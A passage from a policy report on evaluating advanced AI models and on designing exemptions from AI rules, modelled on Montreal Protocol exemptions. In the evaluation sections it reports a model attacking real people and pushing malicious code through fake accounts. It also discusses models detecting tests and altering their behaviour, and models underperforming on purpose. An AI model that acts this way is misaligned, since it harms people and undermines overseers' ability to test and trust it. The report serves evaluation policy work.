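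There were also signs that AI helped. About 69 per cent of the AI group grew cells, against 55 per cent of the others, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

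The models are also old. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got GPT-5 after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper came out in February 2026.

A trial like this can't be completed between releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. Eight weeks in the laboratory would leave two weeks to recruit people, train them and analyse the results. A law that required a separate trial before each new model's release would in effect limit how often developers can release models. Some governments may want that, but a panel should then assess the law as a limit on release frequency.

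A yearly trial would be more practical. Researchers could run it on a model that also takes the quick tests, because nobody yet knows how well quick-test scores predict how much a model helps people in practice. Models beat experts on some written biology tests, yet both groups in the earlier trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Scoring each step rather than the finished task would also provide more information from the same number of participants.

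A positive result would stay useful for longer than a negative one. If a trial found that a 2025 model made novices much more successful, few people would expect a better model to help them less. But the finding that mid-2025 models made little difference can't show that a model released in 2027 would also make little difference.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose governments require that a model behave dangerously in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations of a certain type. If a tester sees no failures, how many conversations must the tester have run to be confident that the model meets this requirement?

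About 3,000 trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a model's true failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000, the model would pass *n* trials in a row with probability 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is 2,995. When no trial fails, the tester can estimate the highest plausible failure rate, at the same level of confidence, by dividing three by the number of trials.

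To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials with no failures.

AISI's 43 runs were more than enough to reveal a problem that occurred in nine of them. But they would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a service handling a million such conversations a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

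The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 100 scenarios 30 times each gets 3,000 results. But if the model does the same thing every time in a given scenario, the tester has only 100 independent results and can claim only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. A panel should ask how many different scenarios a test covers before it looks at the total number of results.

The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble real use. A developer can imitate its customers' requests, but customers may give a new model new kinds of work. The danger can also start before there are any customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion,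 since it tests models for deceptive behaviour and was preparing to sell or supply deeper evaluations. The argument still looks right, because a test at release can't prevent harm that happens inside the company months earlier.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests resemble real use even less if the model can tell the two apart. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

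Suppose a tester ran 3,000 trials, saw no failures, and found the same level of suspicion. The model would have considered that it might be in a test in all but 120 of them. If the panel trusted only those 120, it could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 2.5 per cent, a limit 25 times weaker than the original claim. The tester would need 75,000 trials to get 3,000 in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test.

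That is the most pessimistic reading, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. The 96 per cent figure measures only how often the model suspected a test.

Anthropic has tried to get closer to this by having reviewers read the model's internal activity during tests and score whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. It did in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's test records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, and that estimate is the one a panel would most need.

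Even experts can disagree about what good evaluation results mean. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested caused the improvement.

A tester could measure how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as many of those signs removed as possible. If a model failed none of 3,000 obvious tests but 12 of 3,000 realistic ones, the panel would know not to rely on the first result. If the two rates matched, the panel could be somewhat more confident in that result, although the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

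Developers can also monitor models in real work, where there is no test for the model to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. The obvious drawback of monitoring is that it finds failures only after they have happened in real use.

Test awareness does the most damage to clean results on tests of behaviour. It does much less to three other kinds of evidence.

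*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thinks the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 had attacked real people in July, and when the researchers recreated that incident in simulation, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

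Success at a task is also evidence of capability, because a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can. Failure is less informative, since a model might underperform on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) is a law firm's summary of AISI's 2025 report, which is now a year old. It explains that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, and that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

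Tests of filters should also be fairly reliable, though this is an inference. Even if the chatbot behind a separate filter detects signs of a test, that doesn't affect whether an attacker gets past the filter.

### Who does the testing

Most outside testing of leading models depends on a few specialist organisations and on developers' willingness to give them access. In a pilot METR ran in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

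Access has improved since then. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's position is that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

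OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

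Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can access what OpenAI agrees each project needs. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something by talking to staff, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused. Many safety researchers also told NPR that the programme is much weaker than the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

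These arrangements are voluntary, but the amount of work they take matters more to a panel. Apollo's pilot will use two person-years of staff time on one group of questions about whether models might secretly work against their developer. One assessment of that size for each of the 81 models forecast to exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 would take 162 person-years.

The industry could easily pay for that many people, but people who know how these tests go wrong are hard to find. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and more companies are about to start looking for this expertise.

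| Date | What developers must do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for safety controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | The same six have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | No |
| From 2028 | Large developers covered by Illinois law have an independent audit every year | Yes |

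The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed the first two dates with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they might audit against. If the auditors help write those standards, they may be checking their own work. The companies also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that their new controls will monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

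Illinois has chosen a more realistic schedule. Its law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first US state law to require such audits, gives auditors more than a year to hire and train people. A panel could use that time to find out how many competent teams exist, how many audits each can do, and how many of the teams depend on one developer for most of their income.

### Countries without an institute

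Most countries have no equivalent of AISI, but many could still apply an evaluation requirement, because the duty falls on the developer and a government could accept a report from an institute it trusts. When countries accept each other's results in place of their own, this is called mutual recognition.

Institutes already cooperate in looser ways. In May 2026 AISI and Australia's institute agreed to work together on good testing practice and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on managing AI's risks. AISI is also publishing parts of the software behind its tests. A small country with a few engineers could run some automated tests itself if the developer gave it access to the model.

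The weak point in relying on another country's evaluations is that its institute may not get access to a model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 after giving it only to American testers, the first time it had bypassed the UK institute (AISI). A country that relied on British results would have had none for that model. The gap was temporary, since AISI tested OpenAI's latest model around the same time and tested Mythos 5.2 before release. But the US government had also banned exports of an earlier version of Mythos over the summer. A country that relies on another's results would do well to have agreements with at least two institutes, and to make access for one of them a condition of selling the model.

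A test result from elsewhere is useful to a country only if it covers the product people will use. AISI ran its July test with safeguards off, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but shows little about the version ordinary customers get. The test report should therefore state the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how many different situations the testers tried, and what they could not examine. The country relying on the result should be able to rerun a small sample of the tests.

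Some testing has to be done locally, such as checking whether a filter works in the country's own languages. A regulator could pay a university to run those tests and accept foreign results for the rest.

The practical choice for a country with a large developer but no institute is to have a foreign team test the model, either on site or remotely. If the country refuses for reasons of secrecy, a panel should grade the country's own results lower, as it would for weight security.

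### A sample finding

The evidence so far would support something like the finding below, though no panel has issued it. "Ready" corresponds to grades A and B on the panel's scale, "trial use" to C, and "research" to D.

| Evaluation | Status | What governments could require |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of dangerous abilities | Ready | Run them in a sealed environment before release and after major changes, and report failures and cheating as well as scores |
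| Attempts by paid outsiders to get past filters | Ready | A set number of hours, with questions that the developer has not seen |
| Paired tests of behaviour, with and without obvious signs of a test | Trial use | Report both failure rates and how often the model suspected a test |
| Outside assessors working inside the company | Trial use | One pilot a year at each large developer, with a published list of what it could not examine |
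| Laboratory trials with novices | Trial use | One shared trial a year, which no release has to wait for |
| Proof that a model will behave dangerously less than once in 1,000 real uses | Research | Nothing yet, apart from money for research |

> Large developers can meet the two requirements marked "ready" within six months. Smaller developers and countries without an institute can meet them within a year if they can use an approved outside tester, but the panel does not yet know whether there are enough approved testers. A high score on an ability test is good evidence that a model is dangerous without safeguards, but a low score, or a clean result on a test of behaviour, is not enough to show that it is safe. This finding expires in six months.

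The six-month and one-year dates are guesses, and the panel would need to check them with the testers. It would also have to report costs, and the organisations working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could probably provide the figures.

### Requiring imperfect tests now

Some people would object that this is too cautious, because nobody will have a strong reason to build a good test if governments wait for one before requiring it. They would argue that a legal duty would create customers for better tests, and that the first bad results would show everyone what to fix. The UN scientific panel's warning that clear evidence may come too late supports this objection.

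The ozone record supports this argument. The 1987 treaty required CFC cuts before many companies knew how to make them, which gave them a reason to help find substitutes. If governments had waited for proven substitutes in every industry, the cuts would probably have come much later.

But those rules limited CFC use itself, so a factory could not comply by switching to a poor solvent that left it using just as much CFC. A developer required to run a test, however, can easily comply by running a poor one, and it has little reason to pay for a better one that its model might fail. Testing also gets harder as models improve, and a model, unlike a solvent, may behave differently when it is being tested.

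The ozone precedent therefore fits a rule about results better than a rule about testing. For example, governments could announce that from 2029 a developer must either show an independent tester that its model stays below a stated failure rate or restrict who can use it. That would give companies the same kind of reason to look for a solution as the 1987 treaty did. It would also carry a risk that the treaty did not, because a good enough test may not exist by 2029, and the rule would then restrict access to every advanced model.

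A reasonable compromise is to require the tests that are ready, but not to relax any of a developer's duties when its model passes. If the model shows a dangerous ability or behaves badly, the developer should have to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. Developers would then have much less to gain from choosing an easy test, but they would still prefer one that their models won't fail, so the outside testers should choose the questions. Governments could also charge each developer a fee to pay for better tests, much as the ozone treaty's common fund paid for changes that some countries could not have afforded alone.

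## Choosing the test for exemptions

However carefully governments write a rule for AI developers, some people will ask for an exemption. A hospital may find that the virus filter blocks its doctors' questions, and a small company may find that the filter costs more than the company earns. Governments need a test for deciding which requests to grant.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted two tests for exemptions. In 1992 they adopted a strict one, the essential-use exemption, for CFCs, halons and similar chemicals. In 1997 they adopted a looser one, the critical-use exemption, for the pesticide methyl bromide. Either exemption lets a country keep making or importing a banned chemical for a named purpose, usually for one year at a time.

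### The essential-use test

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, which includes cultural and intellectual life.
- No technically and economically feasible alternative is available that is also acceptable for health and the environment.

Even for an essential use, a country may make or import new supplies only if:

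- users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions; and
- existing stocks, including recycled chemical, can't supply enough of the right quality, bearing in mind what developing countries need.

The condition about health, safety and society makes this test strict, because it excludes any use that fails it, however much giving up that use would cost. If CFCs were the only possible propellant for party string, the company that made it would have no claim to an exemption, even if going without CFCs would bankrupt it. TEAP examines every condition, and its later reports must also consider which uses no longer qualify.

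### The critical-use test

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* keeps the conditions on emissions and stocks almost word for word, but it doesn't require a use of methyl bromide to be necessary for health or for society. The requesting country must determine that going without the pesticide would cause "significant market disruption" and that the user has no feasible alternative suited to the crops and circumstances in the request.

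The decision doesn't define market disruption or give a figure for it. TEAP reviews the claims about alternatives, emissions and stocks, but the parties did not ask it to review the claim about the market. The U.S. government's *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003) emphasises that the parties had left the finding on market disruption "solely to the nominating governments".

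The looser test was stricter about research, setting a condition that the 1992 test lacks. An industrialised country had to show that it had research programmes to develop and introduce alternatives. A developing country had to show that it would adopt alternatives once they proved suitable, or that it had applied for help in finding them.

### Asthma inhalers

Most American production and import of CFCs ended in 1996, but many asthma inhalers still relied on them to push medicine into the lungs, a use that was clearly necessary for health.

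For 2005, the parties authorised up to 1,902 tonnes of CFCs for American inhalers. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005), the agency gave manufacturers 1,820 tonnes, after the Food and Drug Administration worked out how much they needed. One company, Aventis, had asked for an extra 60 tonnes. EPA agreed to the part for inhalers sold in the United States but refused the part for exports, because it didn't know whether health authorities in the importing countries considered those inhalers essential.

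The parties kept the 1992 test but added conditions, which UNEP's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) collects. From 1996, industrialised countries had to ask inhaler companies to show that they were researching CFC-free products and telling doctors and patients about them. Later the parties limited each manufacturer to a year's supply of CFCs. They also decided that, once their 2005 meeting had begun, they would authorise no CFCs for an industrialised country that had no plan to phase out inhalers containing only salbutamol, a common asthma drug.

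These plans replaced a yearly argument about alternatives with a date that companies could prepare for. In April 2005 the FDA announced that CFC inhalers containing salbutamol (albuterol in the US) would no longer count as essential after 31 December 2008.

The research condition was weaker than it looked. GlaxoSmithKline, which sold a CFC-free albuterol inhaler, argued that companies doing no research on alternatives should get no CFCs. EPA replied that the parties had told governments to request information about this research but had not said what to do with it.

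For 2014, the parties approved 447 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers, 235 for China and 212 for Russia, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2*. The parties complained that Russia's conversion was late and welcomed its promise not to apply again. In the United States, every former essential use has moved to an ozone-safe alternative, according to EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers*.

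Russia was still using the exemption 18 years after industrialised countries had banned CFCs, so a strict test doesn't guarantee that exemptions will end quickly. The test did keep the amounts small. The American allowance for 2005 was about 0.2 per cent of all the CFCs that industrialised countries made in 1986.

### Strawberries and tomatoes

Industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide on 1 January 2005, except for exempted uses. The United States asked for 9,921 tonnes that year for 16 crops and other uses.

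The parties could not agree on the request when they met in Nairobi in November 2003. The American delegation told them that a refusal would undermine the treaty's foundation and could break up the domestic coalition that supported it. Some accounts describe this as a threat to leave the treaty. Morrissey (2004), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion and Regulation of Methyl Bromide*, a report for the US Congress, attributes the threat to some American lawmakers. Either way, the other governments had reason to take the warning seriously.

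The parties met again in March 2004 and approved most of the request. The American uses in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* total 8,942 tonnes. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2* lists another 611 tonnes, which the parties added in November. That brought the total to 9,553 tonnes, or 37 per cent of the 1991 level.

Strawberries and tomatoes received only about half of this, though some accounts say they received nearly all of it. The rest covered peppers, melons, orchards, flour mills and many other uses, including 207 tonnes for turfgrass. Other countries also got exemptions for some surprising uses, such as 1.64 tonnes for traditional cheese stores in Britain and 0.15 tonnes for churches, monuments and ships' quarters in Belgium. It is hard to see which market would have suffered if a Belgian church had not been treated for woodworm.

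The March deal capped new American supplies of methyl bromide at 7,659 tonnes, or 30 per cent of the 1991 level, and users had to take the rest from stocks. The treaty had already set the same 30 per cent limit for industrialised countries in 2003 and 2004, so the United States could produce and import as much in the first year of the ban as it could the year before.

The methyl bromide exemption did more damage than the one for inhalers, though the difference in damage was smaller than the difference in tonnage. A tonne of methyl bromide destroys 0.4 times as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11, so 9,553 tonnes would destroy as much as about 3,800 tonnes of CFC-11, twice the American inhaler allowance for the same year.

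American use of methyl bromide then fell, but other countries' use fell faster. The American request for 2009 was 19.5 per cent of the 1991 level, or about half the 2005 amount, according to *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. By then the United States held over 90 per cent of the world's exemptions.

Its allowance for 2015 was 377 tonnes, nearly all for strawberries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2013). By 2024 only Canada still had an exemption, of 3.9 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/15*. It was for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries grow for fruit farms.

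The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* gave Canada 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025 and recorded its commitment not to apply for 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on critical-use exemptions* lists no later approval for Canada, whose exemptions had lasted 21 years. Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting.

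### Why the two tests turned out so differently

One explanation is the wording of the tests. The 1992 test was about society's needs, while the 1997 test was about the effects on particular users in a market. Under the 1997 test, a strawberry grower in California could rely on studies of local fields, even when the methyl bromide committee had found that alternatives worked for strawberries in general.

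The meaning of "disruption" also mattered. Economists whose work supported the American request counted the sales that Californian growers would lose to competitors elsewhere, in research partly funded by the growers' own commission. Other economists considered the welfare of society as a whole and found the phase-out worthwhile. One of them estimated that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs in the American request.

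The wording clearly determined who could apply, since a strawberry field could hardly have passed the 1992 test. It explains less about how much countries used. European countries applied under the same test, and the parties allowed them about 4,390 tonnes for 2005. UNEP records that each country had to apply the criteria again when it licensed actual use. When European officials did this, they found that alternatives had spread since the original requests, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision* allowed only 2,777 tonnes. American use also fell almost to nothing by 2015, even though the parties had not replaced the test.

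A rival explanation is that methyl bromide was harder to replace than CFCs. The American government argued that a CFC substitute that works in one place usually works everywhere, while how well a pesticide works depends on the soil, climate, crop and pests. It reported that the Department of Agriculture had spent $135.5 million on alternatives by 2002, and that reviewing a new pesticide took about 38 months on average. The difficulty was real, though growers and the government had an interest in stressing it.

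UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004) provides independent support. The methyl bromide committee told the meeting that it had recommended a substantial number of exemption requests because national or local rules banned alternatives that were otherwise available. Under either test, it is difficult to refuse a user whose only alternative is illegal.

The industries also differed in structure. GlaxoSmithKline stood to gain customers if its rivals lost their CFCs, so it had a reason to challenge their exemptions, but the companies that made methyl bromide had no replacement to sell.

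The last explanation is political. The American government recalled that many countries had wanted to phase out methyl bromide "and not agriculture", so the loose wording may have been necessary to get a ban at all. On this view, leniency in 2004 kept the United States in the treaty. Some governments at the meeting warned that too little flexibility could block agreement. Nobody can test what would have happened if the exemptions had been refused, but the United States stayed in the treaty and its exemptions ended.

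Leniency had a drawback that is easier to document. Several developing countries refused to speed up their own cuts until they knew how much methyl bromide rich countries would keep using. They argued that they couldn't ask their own farmers to cut back sooner while farmers elsewhere were using more.

The wording was probably as much a result of the politics as a cause of the delay. Still, it gave a determined government a legal basis for its request and meant that TEAP no longer judged the weakest part of the case. In November 2004 the parties went further and gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, agreeing to give a country's request particular consideration when there was no technical or economic basis for a recommendation.

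### The same tests for an AI rule

No AI treaty contains either test, so the rest of this comparison is inference. Suppose governments require the virus filter on every advanced chatbot. A strict clause might read:

A government may exempt a use of a model only if the use is necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and only if no feasible filter would allow it. The developer must limit access to the people who need it, take every affordable step to prevent misuse, and show that no model that already complies with the rule can serve the same purpose.

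A loose clause might read:

A government may exempt a use of a model if it determines that the rule would cause significant market disruption, and no filter is feasible for the developer in its circumstances. The developer must take every feasible step to prevent misuse, show that no model already meeting the rule can do the job, and show that it is working on a way to comply.

In both clauses, existing models that meet the rule take the place of chemical stocks. The table shows how some invented requests might fare.

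| Request | Strict clause | Loose clause |
|---|---|---|
| A public laboratory needs unfiltered answers to study a new virus during an outbreak | Yes, if no compliant model can help | Doubtful, because no market is at risk |
| A hospital finds that every available filter blocks doctors' questions about infections | Yes, until a better filter is available | Yes, if its government finds that the market for medical software would suffer |
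| A small company can't afford the filter and expects to lose its customers to foreign rivals | No | Yes, if its government calls this market disruption and its customers can't switch to a compliant model |
| A large developer wants to release a new model three months before its filter is ready | No | Yes, if its government makes the same finding and no compliant model can do what the new one does |
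| A developer wants to publish its weights, so that users can run the model without any filter | No, unless an essential service depends on it | Yes, on the same two conditions |

The laboratory has the strongest case for an exemption of any entry in the table, even though it fits the loose clause least well. Its government would probably interpret the clause broadly enough to cover it, as Belgium's government did for churches.

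The condition about compliant models could rule out many requests under either clause. If five companies already sell filtered chatbots that can write software, a sixth doesn't need to sell an unfiltered one for that purpose. The halon committee applied the same reasoning to requests that were tiny compared with existing supplies. Most developers claim that their new model does something no other model can, and the condition would help less against those claims.

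The loose clause has two weaknesses that mattered less for methyl bromide. First, so few companies develop the most advanced models that a government could plausibly call trouble at any one of them a market disruption.

An exemption for a pesticide also has a natural limit. A permit for 100 tonnes puts at most 100 tonnes into the air, and the parties can refuse the next request. Yearly review was the main check on methyl bromide, but refusing an AI developer's next request can't recall model weights it has already published.

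These are good reasons to choose the strict clause. The best argument for the loose clause is that it might keep an important country in the agreement. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for strawberries, because an agreement that lost the home country of several leading developers would leave out many of the models it was meant to cover.

If governments need to make that concession, they should probably offer more time and keep the test unchanged. A company that can't afford the filter could get a two-year delay, with a limit on its number of users that falls every six months and a final date that it can't extend. Governments that insist on a market test should at least include a number, such as a 10 per cent rise in prices for users, and let the feasibility panel check the claim. They should also borrow the research condition from the methyl bromide test and state, as the inhaler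 rules did not, that a company with no research programme gets no exemption.

Emergencies need a separate rule, because an outbreak may require action before the next yearly meeting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency once it has notified the Secretariat. TEAP and the Secretariat evaluate the use afterwards. A similar rule for AI could let named staff at a public laboratory use an unfiltered model for 30 days, after which the panel would review their use.

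### Exemptions by category

Existing AI laws mostly exempt whole categories of AI, so a developer whose system falls into one doesn't have to apply for an exemption.

| Law | What it excludes | Limits on the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | None beyond the word "exclusively" |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Systems and models built and used solely for scientific research | Other uses are not covered |
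| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Open-source general-purpose models, from some documentation duties | Models that pose systemic risk get no exemption |
| Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 | National defence, and activities that protect national security | National security work must still respect international law |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Universities, when they do academic research | Commercial work is not covered |

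Exemptions by category are cheap to administer and easy to predict. They also save a panel from handling many small requests. According to Morrissey, American users of one pesticide sent their government 57 petitions in the first round, and AI has many more users than soil fumigants do.

The drawback is that nobody has to show that the exempted activity is necessary or has no safe alternative. A broad exemption for research could cover a company's tests of its own unreleased models. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 happened during such tests, which a rule with that exemption would not have covered.

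National security is a harder case because few governments would submit a military model to an international panel under any test. Exempting a whole category is probably the only realistic option. Deciding what belongs in it is difficult, because the same model may write code for an air force and for a bank. The EU's exemption helps by covering only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the bank's use would remain under the law.

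For open-source models, the EU combines a category with a cut-off, which seems sensible as long as the cut-off still identifies the dangerous models.

EU law also has a procedure much closer to the essential-use test. A national authority can allow a particular high-risk system onto the market before the usual assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and other governments can object. An AI treaty could use this as a model for reviewing individual requests.

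The parties to the ozone treaty also exempted categories of use. They exempted quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation with methyl bromide as a class, but limited the exemption for laboratory uses of banned chemicals more tightly. According to EPA, the laboratory exemption in force in 2005 was due to expire at the end of 2007 unless the parties renewed it. They had also removed particular uses from it, including tests for oil in water and forensic fingerprinting.

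AI laws could likewise give their research exemptions an expiry date and a list of excluded activities that grows as safer methods appear. Tests that give an unreleased model access to the open internet would be a good first entry.

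## Reviewing an exemption request

A user whose case fits no exempt category has to request an exemption, and someone has to check it. In 2003 governments sent the methyl bromide committee 143 requests, which the treaty calls nominations, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III*. In March 2004 the parties recognised that the committee needed to judge nominations more transparently and efficiently, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/5*. They adopted a new procedure that November.

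### From January to the parties' decision

A strawberry grower can't apply to the committee directly. He applies to his government, which decides whether to submit a nomination. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* lays out what happens next:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 January | Governments submit their nominations |
| 7 February | The nominations reach the co-chairs, who pass them to small subgroups of the committee |
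| 28 February | The subgroups finish their initial findings and list their questions |
| 7 March | The co-chairs send both to the government concerned |
| 28 March | The government replies |
| 11 April | The full committee meets and proposes its recommendations |
| Mid-May | The Secretariat publishes the recommendations, after TEAP has assessed them |
| Early July | The government can meet the committee during the parties' mid-year talks |
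| Early August | The government sends missing evidence, or appeals |
| Late August | The committee reassesses disputed and incomplete cases |
| Early October | The parties receive the final report |
| End of the year | The parties decide |

The government learns the subgroup's view five weeks before the full committee settles its own, so it can correct a mistake early. Almost all the steps after May give the government a chance to argue back. This makes the process fair but slow, and governments that submitted nominations in January 2012 were asking for methyl bromide to use in 2014.

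Requests under the stricter essential-use test go through a similar process. According to TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009), they are due by 31 January, TEAP reports by 30 April, and the parties decide later that year. Committee members sometimes visit the factory concerned.

### How the rules protect applicants

The government requesting an exemption has the burden of proof. In 2013 the United States requested 0.31 tonnes of methyl bromide for fresh dates that it said had to reach the market within three days. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, the committee refused because effective alternatives were commercially available and the United States had not substantiated the three-day deadline.

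The committee applies assumptions called standard presumptions to every case unless a government shows that its circumstances differ. One might be the dose growers need when they cover the soil with a film that keeps the gas in. The committee must publish these assumptions, justify them, and get the parties' approval every year. Otherwise it could cut a grower's request from 250 kilograms per hectare to an assumed dose of 200 without the grower ever learning why (both figures are invented).

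When the committee proposes a cut, it must give its reasons, cite studies, and show where the alternative works in similar circumstances. These requirements make disagreements more precise. In 2012, all but one member agreed to restore 45.9 tonnes to an American strawberry request because the maker of a rival pesticide had withdrawn that product. The dissenter wanted to restore 8.3 tonnes less, believing that alternatives would work on at least 470 hectares rather than 421.

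The committee should treat similar requests alike, whatever their size or country, and must explain any difference in treatment. For example, in 2012 it told both Australia and Canada that they could grow about a tenth of their strawberry runners without soil, and so without methyl bromide.

If the evidence is too thin, the committee can class the request as "unable to assess", but it must then say exactly what is missing. It did this in 2012 with an American request to fumigate dry-cured pork. The United States responded with a survey of its producers, which showed that some plants fumigated far more often than others. The committee accepted that nothing else worked, but recommended 34 per cent less fumigant than the United States had asked for, mainly by having the heaviest users fumigate one time fewer each year.

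New evidence can also change a recommendation. In May 2013 the medical committee recommended only 106 of the 212 tonnes of CFCs that Russia wanted for asthma inhalers. After Russia supplied more information, the committee concluded that only six months' supply might put patients at risk, because many poor patients relied on a list of free medicines that would not include additional imported inhalers. It then recommended all 212 tonnes. In 2009 the United States cut a request for CFCs for epinephrine inhalers from 67 tonnes to 52 and sent more evidence, but TEAP (2009) was still "unable to recommend" it.

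That phrase is less helpful than the methyl bromide categories because it could mean either that the use fails the test or that the evidence is missing. A feasibility panel for AI should distinguish between these two cases.

### Emergencies, time limits and reports

The normal procedure takes nearly a year, so essential uses also have an emergency route, with the same 20-tonne limit as methyl bromide. The government must first get the Secretariat's permission, whereas for methyl bromide it only has to notify the Secretariat. The Secretariat consults TEAP and tries to transfer an amount that the parties have already authorised for someone else.

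Canada used the emergency exemption for methyl bromide after finding that pests in packaged pasta had become resistant to another fumigant. It treated two warehouses with 4.74 tonnes and reported this to the committee, which suggested ways to avoid a repeat. Though small, this was nine-tenths of what Canada requested for its strawberry runners for a whole year. An emergency limit that looks strict compared with a country's past use can be generous once that use has fallen.

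For ordinary essential-use exemptions, TEAP's handbook calls for reviewing the amount every year and reviewing whether the use is still essential every two years.

From the end of 2005, countries requesting another exemption for methyl bromide had to report how much they had produced, imported and exported under the last one, according to UNEP. They also had to submit a national plan for ending their critical uses, including how quickly new alternatives might spread. By 2012 the committee had removed a question about the spread of alternatives from some of its forms, because governments rarely or never answered it. The procedure didn't force them to answer, so a feasibility panel would need the right to return incomplete forms.

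### Traditional medicines in Chinese inhalers

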